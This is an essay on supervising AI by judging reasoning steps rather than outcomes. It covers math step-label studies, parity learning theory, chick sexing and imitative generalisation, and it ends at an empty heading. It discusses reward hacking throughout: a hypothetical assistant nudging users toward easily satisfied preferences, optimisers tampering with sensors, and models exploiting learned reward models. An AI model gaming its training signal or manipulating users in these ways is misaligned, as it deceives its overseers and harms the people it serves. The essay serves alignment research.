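# Supervising AI on tasks with no human-checkable steps

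## What supervising steps requires, and when a task seems not to allow it

In step supervision, people train or check an AI system by judging the individual steps of its work. In outcome supervision, the main alternative, they judge only the final result. The two are also called process-based and outcome-based supervision. Many AI safety researchers prefer step supervision because a system rewarded for sound steps has less to gain from making a bad result look good. But step supervision requires somebody who can say what the steps are. A radiologist may see at a glance that a scan is abnormal, and an experienced scientist may sense within minutes that a project isn't worth doing, but both may be unable to break the judgment into parts that a colleague could check. Such tasks may leave training on results as the only option, and that kind of training tends to encourage cheating.

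### One sum, marked twice

A school arithmetic problem shows the difference. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A language model at DeepMind correctly answered 12. Someone marking by outcome compares the 12 with the answer key and gives full marks.

Someone marking by step reads both lines of the working. The first multiplies three outings by two masks to get six masks a day, which is correct. The second has Tyrion going out "6 face masks every day", adds that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies six by two. The multiplication is correct, but the reasoning given for it is nonsense, so the line fails. Training on answers alone would reward this solution as much as one with sound reasoning.

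Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, chose that example because it was bad, but they also measured how common the problem was. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. For step feedback, they had a model imitate solutions written by people, and they also asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a model's working, which gave them 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The two kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer accuracy. A model that learned from answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one that imitated human working got 22.3% wrong. But among the problems each model answered correctly, the first made at least one bad step in 19.8% of cases and the imitator in 11.4%. These figures are averages over raters who often disagreed. Counting only the errors that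 both raters saw gives 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting any error that either rater saw gives 31.7% and 18.0%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the imitator made fewer errors by either count.

A year later a team at OpenAI got a clearer win for steps on harder material. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had labellers go through a model's solutions to problems from MATH, a much more difficult dataset, and mark each step positive, negative or neutral until they hit the first bad one. About 800,000 of these labels, on 75,000 solutions, went into training a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's work. It scores a whole solution by multiplying its step scores:

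score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that step i is correct, and the product is its estimate of the probability that all the steps are correct. When the reward model chose the best of many attempts at each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, the reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on outcomes.

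That comparison was not quite fair, since the two reward models had trained on different solutions. So the team ran a smaller version in which both kinds of reward model trained on identical solutions, with the large step-trained model labelling them in place of humans. The reward model trained on step labels again did better, at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues favour credit assignment as the explanation, because step labels show where a long solution went wrong, which a single "wrong" at the end does not.

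Mathematics is close to the best case for supervising steps. Solutions are written line by line, and a competent person can judge each line. The labellers at OpenAI also had the correct final answer, and DeepMind's annotators had a full reference solution. This made their job much easier than that of someone supervising a thirty-year forecast, who has to judge the steps without knowing the outcome.

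### Why supervise steps at all

Since then, the case for step supervision as a way to improve accuracy in math has weakened. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first version that was rewarded only for correct final answers and for following the required format. During training, its score on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any grading of its reasoning steps. DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps early on but abandoned the approach. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how several research projects unfolded, lists three reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and the model in training ends up exploiting flaws in the model that rewards its steps.

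*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also supports this view, with a proof that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the length of the task, provided the training data cover the possible courses of action well enough. On a long task, those factors can still mean a lot of extra data. The theorem also assumes a correct outcome signal, which many important tasks lack.

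The better argument for supervising steps does not depend on test scores. Stuhlmüller and Byun made it in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They put machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems built on "human-understandable task decompositions", whose reasoning steps people supervise directly. At the other end are systems that designers tune as a whole for the final result.

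They preferred the first kind for two reasons. First, it works where outcomes are unavailable. Nobody can observe how old the first stone tools are, but archaeologists trust their estimates because they can reason about the sediment layer that held the tools and date that layer by the magnetism of its minerals. Long-range forecasting and policy pose a similar problem for a trainer, because the outcome arrives decades late or never. Second, a system whose reward doesn't depend on an outcome measure has no such measure to game. Outcome measures are nearly always proxies for what one cares about, and if tampering with a sensor raises the score more easily than doing the job, a sufficiently capable optimiser will end up tampering.

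The second reason is somewhat overstated, because human approval of a step is also a measure, and a system can learn to produce steps that merely look good. Step supervision does remove the reward for consequences that the supervisor never considered. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction. It could earn more reward by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action by itself, the assistant may still nudge them, but it gets no reward for their later satisfaction, so training doesn't encourage the nudging.

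In its essay, Ought acknowledges that the "fundamental problem" of such systems is reducing long tasks to short ones that are meaningful on their own. The tasks it most wanted help with were multi-decade forecasting, AI policy, institutional planning and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). Outcomes are hardest to get for these tasks, but few people could write down the steps either.

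### What counts as a usable set of steps

"Steps" is too loose a word for what the method needs. Call a split of a task a human-checkable decomposition if it meets three conditions:

1. Somebody knows what the parts are.
2. A person can judge each part.
3. If all the parts are correct, the whole is correct.

The mask problem easily meets all three, but recognising a face fails the first. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that any description we can give of an acquaintance would fit millions of other people, yet we could tell him apart from all of them at a glance. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A tacit judgement is one that a skilled person makes reliably without being able to say how.

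Laying out a computer chip can fail the second condition. If a program places one component after another, the steps are visible, but a placement isn't right or wrong in the way a multiplication is. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can optimise layouts for power consumption and chip area, whereas judging the process would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design. Most would-be supervisors lack that knowledge, so they can't judge the steps even when they can see them.

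The OpenAI project itself ran into a failure of the third condition. In the first phase of labelling, people approved one step at a time and the model continued from there. A step could count as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify but brought the solution no nearer. Lightman and colleagues report that many solutions got stuck in long runs of such steps, so the problem stayed unsolved even though every line passed inspection. This failure is at least visible, because the answer is missing. It would be worse if sound pieces added up to a false conclusion that looked finished. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) fear this could happen with evidence that a new AI system is safe.

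### No steps, or no known steps

A task may have steps even when experts can't say what they are. People tend to cite Polanyi for the claim that such tasks have no steps, but he allowed that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, even though the performer could not have named them. He also described experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. Once someone had identified the cues, they were easy to observe, and some subjects in related experiments used them deliberately, so knowledge that had been tacit became explicit.

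But Polanyi also wrote that nobody acquires a skill merely by learning to perform its fragments, since the learner must also discover the knack of coordinating them. A study of movement may therefore identify the parts of a skill, and even let a coach judge each one, without meeting the third condition above.

The claim that no decomposition exists is very strong and hard to establish, since a failed search shows only that nobody has found one. It is also literally false for any computer program. A neural network classifies a scan through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, each of which a person with a calculator could check. But all of them can be correct while the network mistakes a shadow for a tumour. So the serious version of the claim is that no decomposition meets all three conditions at once, and whether that holds depends partly on who is judging. A specialist can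 judge parts that a layman can't, and perhaps a layman with good tools can too. The parts also don't have to match how the expert reached the answer. If a pupil guesses 12, a classmate may still be able to write out working that shows why 12 is right.

This difference matters a lot to anyone deciding how to train a system. If the steps exist but are unknown, looking for them might be worth the money.

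### Judging the whole

Missing steps don't by themselves make a task hard to supervise. Almost anyone can reliably say whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down criteria that pick out every bus and nothing else. This is a holistic judgement, meaning a verdict on a whole piece of work that isn't built up from verdicts on its parts. A developer can collect many such judgements and train on them. This is outcome supervision with a person's label as the outcome, and it works well for identifying buses.

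Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, use the bus to distinguish fuzzy tasks from hard-to-supervise ones. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, so reasonable experts may disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues consider some fuzzy tasks easy to supervise, including much everyday writing. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists broadly agreed, wrongly, that light must travel through this medium.

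"Systematically" is the important word in that definition. If labellers occasionally miss a bus at random, the errors will average out with more labels. But if they all tend to overrate research papers with confident abstracts, more labels will teach the model to write confident abstracts, and training it harder will strengthen this tendency.

Reliable verdicts can also come too late or be too dangerous to obtain. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suspects that alignment research may have too few tasks whose outcomes are safe to observe, which could make it harder to automate than capabilities research. Running a new system to see whether it does harm is a reliable check in one sense, but nobody should want to rely on it, because it reveals harm only after the harm has happened.

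### The argument under test

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not want. For general tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer, DeepSeek scored its model's answers with a reward model trained to imitate human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training against this reward could lead to reward hacking, and the company used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

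With that, the pessimistic argument fits into four premises:

1. Step supervision needs a human-checkable decomposition of the task.
2. Some important tasks have no such decomposition.
3. Where step supervision is impossible, the only alternative is outcome supervision.
4. Outcome supervision invites reward hacking.

If all four premises are true, anyone who trains a system on those tasks risks reward hacking, however careful they are, but each premise has a weakness.

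Premise 1 is nearly true by definition when people do the judging, but step labels can come from other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) surveys the options, which include having a model finish a solution many times from a given step to see how often it reaches the right answer, and having a computer check the step in Lean, a formal language for proofs. These methods save a great deal of human labour in mathematics. They are little help in strategy or radiology, because sampling needs a known final answer and Lean needs a claim that someone can state formally. Even for software agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that whether a single action was correct is not clear-cut, and researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Step supervision of this kind is an indirect form of outcome supervision, so it inherits any flaws in the outcome measure.

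Premise 2 relies on an ambiguity between steps that don't exist and steps that nobody has found. Most of the evidence people offer for it, such as experts who can't explain what they do, supports only the weaker claim that nobody has found the steps.

Premise 3 leaves out intermediate arrangements such as foresight approval. In this method, used in *MONA* (2025), an overseer rewards a step for how useful it looks before anyone has seen its consequences.

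Premise 4 is also vague, because "invites" covers anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. Uesato and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that step feedback suits the rest. User satisfaction is easy to fake, whereas a whole number on an answer sheet is hard to fake, though the mask problem shows that bad reasoning can still produce the right one. The alternative to judging outcomes also matters. DeepSeek avoided learned judges of both steps and results because its researchers had seen models exploit them.

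How much of the argument survives probably varies a good deal from task to task. Three questions help to find out:

1. Is a breakdown into steps really missing, or has nobody found it yet?
2. Can people check the whole result, in time and safely?
3. What happened when someone trained a system on the task, or taught a person to do it?

If a task can be broken down in a way that meets the three conditions, premise 2 doesn't apply to it. If only the whole result can be checked dependably, premise 2 still applies, but premise 4 is much weaker, as it is with buses. The third question is included because it is easy to get the first two wrong by reasoning alone. It may take only an afternoon to teach a skill that seemed impossible to explain, and a result that looks easy to check may also be easy to fake.

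## What intermediate steps are worth in learning parity

Parity is a simple enough puzzle that one can calculate how much step labels help. Each example pairs a row of bits (ones and zeros) with an answer, "odd" or "even", which describes the number of ones in a certain subset of the bits. The subset is the same for every row, and the learner has to predict the answers for new rows without being told which bits are in it. The answer key is always right, so the learner can't exploit a flawed outcome measure, and the only open question is how much the step labels help.

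### Eight bits out of thirty-two

If each row has 32 bits and the hidden subset contains eight of them, there are 10,518,300 possible subsets. A wrong choice still gives the right answer on half of all rows, so each example rules out about half of the wrong choices that remain. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong choice has survived is below 1%. The learner therefore has enough information early, but finding the right subset is still difficult. A guess with seven positions right and one wrong doesn't help the search, because it is correct on only half of all rows, like any other wrong choice.

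Now suppose a teacher who knows the subset adds intermediate results. The teacher splits the eight bits into four pairs and records whether each pair contains an odd number of ones. Combining these four results in pairs gives two more, and combining those two gives the answer, for seven results in all. To explain the first result, the learner has to find the right two bits among 32, so there are 496 pairs to try. Each explained result is added to the pool, so the last step has 38 items and 703 possible pairs. Over all seven steps, the learner tries at most 4,179 pairs instead of 10.5 million subsets. About 19 examples now give the same 99% confidence, so the labels greatly reduce the search but only slightly reduce the data needed.

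### What networks learn with and without the labels

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, in which each update changes the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce its average error, rather than by trying candidates one by one. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that with step labels, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input an item at a time) learns the parity of half of its d input bits in a number of updates that is polynomial in d. Without the labels, it stays close to chance accuracy unless the number of updates is exponential in d. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 32-bit rows. It learned easily with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

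Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that their one-layer transformer learns any parity in a single update, given the correct intermediate results and somewhat more than d² examples. But in their experiments with 64-bit rows and a hidden subset of 32 bits, step labels alone weren't enough. A model that had to build each step on its own earlier output got better at the steps, but its answers were never better than chance, because one early mistake spoils everything after it. Training worked when the model received the correct earlier results as input, or when a filter blanked out the later steps until the earlier ones were working.

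Without labels, the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is correct. Kim and Suzuki use a bound on how much it varies from subset to subset:

variance of the gradient ≤ F² / N

Here F is a limit on the size of the model's own gradient, and N is the number of possible subsets. For subsets of 32 bits out of 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the typical difference is at most about F divided by 1.4 billion. Tiny errors in the calculation can hide a difference that small.

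These theorems have limits. Both positive results depend on giving the network the correct earlier steps during training. Kim and Suzuki's transformer also has the operation of combining two bits built in, so it only has to learn which positions to combine. Their negative result assumes worst-case errors in the gradient, and Wies and colleagues concede that theirs covers only gradient descent on the full dataset. A network trained on small random batches can learn parity efficiently from answers alone if it is given a contrived starting point.

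Linear algebra can also find the subset. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with one unknown per position for whether that bit is in the subset. About 40 examples are enough to solve for 32 unknowns by Gaussian elimination, which cancels unknowns one at a time. The answer key must be free of errors, because one wrong equation can spoil the solution. Still, the method shows that parity is hard for certain learners rather than inherently hard.

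Wies and colleagues extended their positive result to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided the teacher labels the output of every logic gate in the calculation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these include functions that no efficient method can learn from answers alone.

### Who writes the labels

These results assume that somebody can write the labels. To choose a useful pair such as "bit 3 and bit 5", a teacher must already know that both bits belong to the subset, and a teacher who knows all eight could hand over the list. Someone who doesn't know the subset could still label pairs correctly, because it takes only a second to see whether two bits differ, but the labels would be useless if the pairs came from outside the subset. So the hard condition for a human-checkable decomposition is knowing what the parts are. The theorems show that this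 knowledge can be extremely valuable, but they don't help a radiologist who lacks it.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, worked out how much data step labels can save. They compare the true rule with every rival rule that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each rival, P is the share of inputs on which it matches the true rule in both steps and answer. The value of the labels is then

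I(ε) = the smallest value of −ln P among these rivals

and the number of examples needed grows as d / I(ε) instead of d / ε, where d now measures how many candidate rules there are. Suppose the closest rival gives a wrong answer on one input in a thousand but goes through different steps on half of them. Then −ln P is about 0.69, compared with 0.001 from answers alone, so each labelled example is worth roughly 700 unlabelled ones. Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show that no learner can get round this measure. If the steps have no connection with the answer, the labels add nothing.

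In parity, a wrong subset that differs from the true one in one position matches it on half of all rows, with or without the intermediate steps. I(ε) is therefore the same in both cases, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, where the step labels mostly reduce the amount of searching.

Step labels can also do harm. Altabaa and colleagues give a case in which the available models can reproduce every answer but none of the steps. Training on answers alone would work in that case, but training on both answers and steps is not guaranteed to. This seems a real danger when experts reach good verdicts and then give reasons that had little to do with how they reached them.

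### When outcomes are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* seems to suggest the opposite, because its main theorem shows that the extra data needed to learn from outcomes grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. The theorem depends on "coverage", which roughly means that the training data must contain the choices a good policy (a way of choosing actions) would make.

Suppose a robot passes through 20 rooms in a fixed order and leaves each by the left or the right door. Every door is worth some number of points, but the record of each run shows only the total. If the robot chooses at random, each door appears in about half of the records, whereas any particular route appears in about one in a million. The theorem shows that learning from totals requires only data that covers each choice in each situation, not whole routes as was commonly thought. The learner can look for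 point values for the 40 doors that add up to the recorded total for each run, and then use those values as step rewards.

This is less comforting for language models, because when a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, its situation includes everything it has written so far. Once two outputs differ, they never reach the same situation again, so covering the choices means covering whole outputs. DeepSeek still succeeded with outcome rewards because its model could already solve some of the competition problems at the start, so its own attempts included good solutions to learn from.

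The theorem also assumes that the outcome is a sum. For that case, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found exactly how much outcome labels add to the number of records needed. That number grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, and outcome labels account for one extra factor of the number of steps in the guarantee. But if the record shows only whether the robot chose correctly in every room, a run with 19 correct doors looks the same as a run with none. Ren and Xie prove that any learner working from fixed records may then need on the order of 2ᴴ of them for H steps, or about a million for 20 rooms, even with equally good coverage. Parity is hard for a similar reason, because being nearly right earns no credit.

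Even when the learner chooses what to try, a short task can take far more attempts to learn from outcomes alone than from step rewards. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent under a similar coverage condition. But they also constructed a class of two-step problems that require about d² attempts with step rewards and exponentially many in d with outcomes alone, where d is the number of dimensions in the reward function.

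Many long arguments need every step to be right. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable. On average 99 steps are correct, but only 37% of runs contain no error. Emadi also studies how well outcomes can reveal whether an early step was good. In this model, later steps blur the difference, because good and bad beginnings can lead to similar middles. If a fraction η of the difference survives each step, a learner with n outcomes can judge steps only up to about this far from the end:

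H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Δ² measures how different the good and bad versions are at the moment of the step. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the limit is about 110 steps when η = 0.9 and 32 when η = 0.7. Beyond the limit, the number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with distance.

The results don't contradict one another. The parity theorems concern the number of updates made by a particular kind of learner, while *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* concerns the amount of data and doesn't consider computation. Emadi's exponential bound also concerns data, but Emadi points out that the coverage requirement grows exponentially in these long processes, so the polynomial guarantee no longer helps.

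### Scoring steps from outcomes alone

A developer who has an outcome measure but no decomposition can still score a step, by comparing how often the model succeeds when it continues from just before the step and from just after it. If 40 of 100 continuations succeed from before it and 55 of 100 from after it, the step scores +0.15. This difference is called the step's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

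V is the success rate from situation s, and Q is the success rate after taking action a in s, with the same policy finishing the task in both cases.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the advantage of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as a step reward. The advantages along an attempt add up to its final result minus the success rate at the start. Since every attempt starts with the same success rate, the policy that collects the most advantage on average also has the best outcomes. Steps that only pad the work earn nothing.

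Using Q as the reward is common in practice, but it can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the continuing policy chooses at random between two routes. One succeeds 60% of the time regardless of the later moves. The other always succeeds if the final move is right, but the continuing policy makes that move only 10% of the time. Its success rate from the start is therefore 35%.

| Route | Q after step 1 | Q after step 2 | Q after the best step 3 | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
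|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +0.25 |
| Needs the right last move | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.65 |

Adding up Q favours the route that fails 40% of the time, while adding up advantages favours the one that can always succeed.

Computed scores need no human decomposition, but they can't always replace one. In the 32-bit example, a policy that picks eight positions at random succeeds 50.000005% of the time. One correct pick raises that to about 50.00002%, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of continuations. Even after seven correct picks, the rate is only 52%. The teacher's labels were valuable because they contained knowledge of the subset, which continuations can't supply until the learner has almost found it.

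Extra continuations may also help less than expected. In Emadi's test on school maths problems, a language model's continuations from the same point were so strongly correlated that no number of them was worth much more than two independent ones.

Prospects are better when the outcome depends mostly on whether the steps are correct. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of models that write out their thoughts before predicting whether a piece of work is correct. If the prediction is accurate and depends closely on which steps are valid, those thoughts must contain information about the steps, even though training rewards only the prediction. The argument is weaker when the outcome depends less on the steps, as is probably the case in strategy, where a sound decision can still turn out badly.

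*VeriGate* (2026), which combines the two kinds of reward, describes outcome rewards as hard to hack when the verifier is trustworthy. Step scores computed from outcomes are no safer than that verifier. If it counts a tampered sensor reading as success, the tampering will get a high score. Reward hacking returned in an experiment that based approval of steps on outcomes.

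## Chick sexing and how an unexplained skill was put into words

Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to stop feeding them as early as possible, but a young rooster doesn't grow its comb until about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, people in Japan discovered how to tell the sexes apart within a day of hatching, and in 1934 schools teaching the skill opened in Washington State and California. Chick sexing later interested philosophers and psychologists because experts often can't say how they decide. This makes it a good test of premise 2, the claim that some tasks have no human-checkable decomposition.

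### How sexers learned the job

The chicks arrive in trays of 100 when they are a few hours old. The sexer picks one up, squeezes out its droppings and spreads open its vent to expose the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. The sexer looks for about half a second, then puts the chick in the male tray or the female one. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals about how they had learned this. None remembered seeing a simple diagram. They had sorted live birds, and experts had checked their work. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. This is outcome supervision with a very reliable check. This training worked, but slowly. The professionals estimated that they had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six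 years to reach their best level, while sorting roughly a million birds a year.

Those last few percentage points mattered a lot. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 95% accuracy, a sexer would have lost $8 on every thousand chicks. At 98% the sexer would have earned $2.80 per thousand, and at 99.4%, the average that the five gave for their best work, $7.84.

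Even here there was some reward hacking, because sexers could hide possible mistakes by calling every doubtful chick male. This presumably worked because a male among the hens eventually grows a comb, while nobody raises the chicks in the male tray to check them. Dissection would have shown any one chick's sex, but a hatchery can't dissect them all.

### From an expert's circles to a written rule

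Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to find the difference between the sexes in a published set of 18 pictures. Most of the other psychologists he asked had failed too. Then he found Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, through a newspaper profile. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson work and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they could see the difference themselves. The male bead bulges outwards, while the female one is flat or hollow. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that the sketch captured the difference.

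The rule came from Carlson, who knew where to look, and two outsiders, who described what was there. This is encouraging for extracting steps from experts, because an expert who can't explain a skill may still be able to point to what matters. But the skill was less mysterious than its reputation, since the sexers knew they were looking for the bead, and some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

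The psychologists turned the rule into a one-page instruction sheet with two steps. The reader first finds two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and looks between their ends or slightly above them, then judges the shape of the swelling there. The chick is male if the swelling is round like a ball or watermelon, and female if it is flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree.

The researchers tested the sheet on 36 students and academics who had no experience of chicks. Everyone first sorted the 18 pictures by intuition, knowing only that half were male. One group then read the sheet for about a minute and sorted the pictures again in a new order, while the other group sorted them again without it. Neither group found out which answers had been right. The group that read the sheet improved from 60.5% correct to 84%. The other group went from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second look by itself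 didn't help. The five professionals, who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72%.

Biederman and Shiffrar thought another result was more important. For each picture, they calculated the share of novices and the share of professionals who got it right. The correlation between the two groups' scores was .21 before the novices were instructed and .82 afterwards. The novices were now missing the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that both groups were relying on the shape of the bead or on something closely tied to it. A correlation of .82 is about as high as this test could produce, because five professionals are too few to give stable scores. When the psychologists split the professionals at random, the two halves' scores correlated at only .57. By the standard correction for unreliable scores, even a perfect match between novices and professionals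 would have produced a correlation of about .85.

### How much the rule explains

The pictures were unusual, so the result does not establish that a minute of reading is worth more than 24 years of practice. An earlier researcher had made them to illustrate rare and difficult types. They suited the experiment because the correlation would have been meaningless if the professionals had made no mistakes. When the psychologists weighted each picture by how often its type occurs among real chicks, the professionals scored 84.1% and the instructed novices 89.8%.

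That still leaves the professionals far below their usual 98%. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest of the gap comes from using still pictures. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure so that the bead swells and shrinks, which probably makes its shape clearer. In one picture, the viewing angle made a hollow female bead look as if it bulged, and all five professionals called it male. None of them had seen pictures of this kind before.

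The experiment also has two design weaknesses. The instructed and uninstructed participants came from different universities instead of being assigned to groups at random. More seriously, the psychologists tested the rule on the same 18 pictures they had used to work it out, so a rule that fitted those pictures by luck would also have passed. Luck seems unlikely, because some sexers had described the same difference in their own words. New pictures would have been a better test, but the psychologists knew of no others.

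Nobody tested the instructed novices on live birds. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that they would match professionals straight away, because the job also takes very skilled hands. Even if the novices could handle the birds and maintained their 89.8% accuracy, they would missort about 100 chicks in every thousand, while a professional would missort fewer than 20. Professionals spent years closing that gap, mostly by learning rare types in which the shape of the bead isn't apparent. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of labelled pictures could greatly speed up this learning. That seems right, but an album would give a supervisor examples to match against, not steps to check.

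The sheet is a decomposition that works for most chicks. It names the parts, and a novice can judge each one. The third condition, that correct parts make a correct whole, holds for the common types but fails for some of the rare ones. Psychologists had looked at the pictures for decades and found nothing, so they could fairly say they knew of no decomposition, but that was poor evidence about whether one existed.

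It is less clear how far this carries over to other tasks. Chick sexing has only two possible answers, most of the information is in one small spot, and dissection can show which answer is right. Being able to check the answer matters most, because without pictures of chicks whose sex was known, the psychologists could not have told a good rule from a plausible bad one.

### Whether the skill is unusual

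Some sexers describe their judgements as pure intuition. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), quotes one who recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey argues that this is ordinary, because people recognise a chair or a tiger just as fast and hardly anyone can say how. The difference to explain is that people learn to recognise tigers without trying, but learn to sex chicks only with great effort.

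Horsey argues that people pick up useful cues unconsciously, but only from features they are already attending to. Faces and animals naturally draw the eye to the right places, perhaps because of evolution, but nothing draws it to the right part of a chick's vent. Training directs the learner's attention there, and the learner then picks up the cues unconsciously. The experiment fits this account well, since Biederman could see the difference as soon as Carlson had circled the right spots.

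Horsey also argues that judgements which feel holistic are built from separate cues. The main evidence comes from reading. When psychologists asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", many said yes, apparently because it sounds like "rose". Skilled readers feel that they take in words whole, yet they seem to be converting letters into sounds. This is suggestive, but only as an analogy, because experimenters can change a word one letter at a time and nobody has a comparable set of separate features for chicks.

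Even when cues exist, people may also be unable to name them. In 1940 Britain urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. The few enthusiasts who were already good at it didn't know how they had learned, so the training centres had to develop their courses largely by trial and error.

Researchers can sometimes find the cues statistically instead. Professional face examiners, who compare photographs to decide whether they show the same person, are much better at it than novices. Towler and colleagues asked examiners to rate how similar 11 features were in pairs of faces, then calculated which ratings best predicted the right answer. The best predictors were ears and marks such as scars and moles, and novices had undervalued both. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* (2022) reports that a course teaching novices to compare these features improved their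 accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage. No examiner had to explain anything, but the researchers needed a starting list of features and pairs of faces with known answers.

### Imitative generalisation

If an AI system learns from more data than any person could read, there may be no human expert like Carlson to ask. In 2020, AI safety researchers proposed a way to search for the instruction sheet automatically. They called it learning the prior (a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data), and it later became known as imitative generalisation. It is more a research programme than a working method.

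The usual illustration is a system that learns dog breeds from labelled photographs. All the huskies in these photographs happen to be standing on snow. The system then has to label new photographs, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network may have learned that a lot of white at the bottom of the picture means "husky". That rule fits the old photographs as well as "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but it fails on the new ones. A person would find the second rule much more believable, and imitative generalisation tries to make use of that:

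1. The system proposes some written notes, for example a guide to recognising each breed.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are in themselves.
3. People take the notes as given and use them to predict the labels of photographs whose breed is already known.
4. The system searches for the notes with the best combined score for plausibility and accurate predictions. Because this takes a huge number of judgements, models learn to imitate the people in steps 2 and 3.
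5. People use the winning notes to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns from those labels how to label the rest.

The score is

score(z) = ln P(z) + Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here z is the notes and P(z) is how plausible people find them. The sum has one term for each labelled photograph xᵢ, which uses the probability that someone with the notes gives to the correct label yᵢ. If the two husky rules predict the old labels equally well, their sums are equal. If people also find the fluffy-dog rule a thousand times more plausible than the white-pixel rule, the fluffy-dog rule scores higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

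The chick pictures show how accuracy and plausibility trade off in the score. Someone who guesses at random gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5, and the natural logs of those probabilities add up to −12.5 over 18 pictures. Someone who uses the sheet, is 84% sure each time and is right 84% of the time gets about −7.9. The sheet would therefore score higher than a blank page unless people found it at least about 96 times less plausible. With a thousand pictures, its advantage in accuracy would outweigh almost any doubt about its plausibility. So on large datasets, plausibility matters mainly for choosing between notes that fit the data about equally well, as with the huskies.

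Step 5 is there for safety. People generalize from snow to grass with help from the notes, and the final model only copies what they do on photographs of the same kind, so it never has to do that by itself.

In imitative generalisation, people have to make the predictions from the notes, so notes that leave out the useful information get a low score. A simpler scheme would have a system make predictions and explain them, and would penalise explanations that sound wrong. Nothing in that scheme ties the explanation to the system's real reasons, so the system could predict from white pixels while writing about fluffy coats.

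Biederman and Shiffrar tested their sheet in much the same way. They gave it to people who knew nothing else about chick sexing, and scored it by how accurately those people judged cases with known answers. Carlson's approval of the sketch was a rough check that it was plausible. The main difference is that the psychologists had one candidate, found by talking to an expert, whereas imitative generalisation would have to search a vast number.

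### A partial trial with language models

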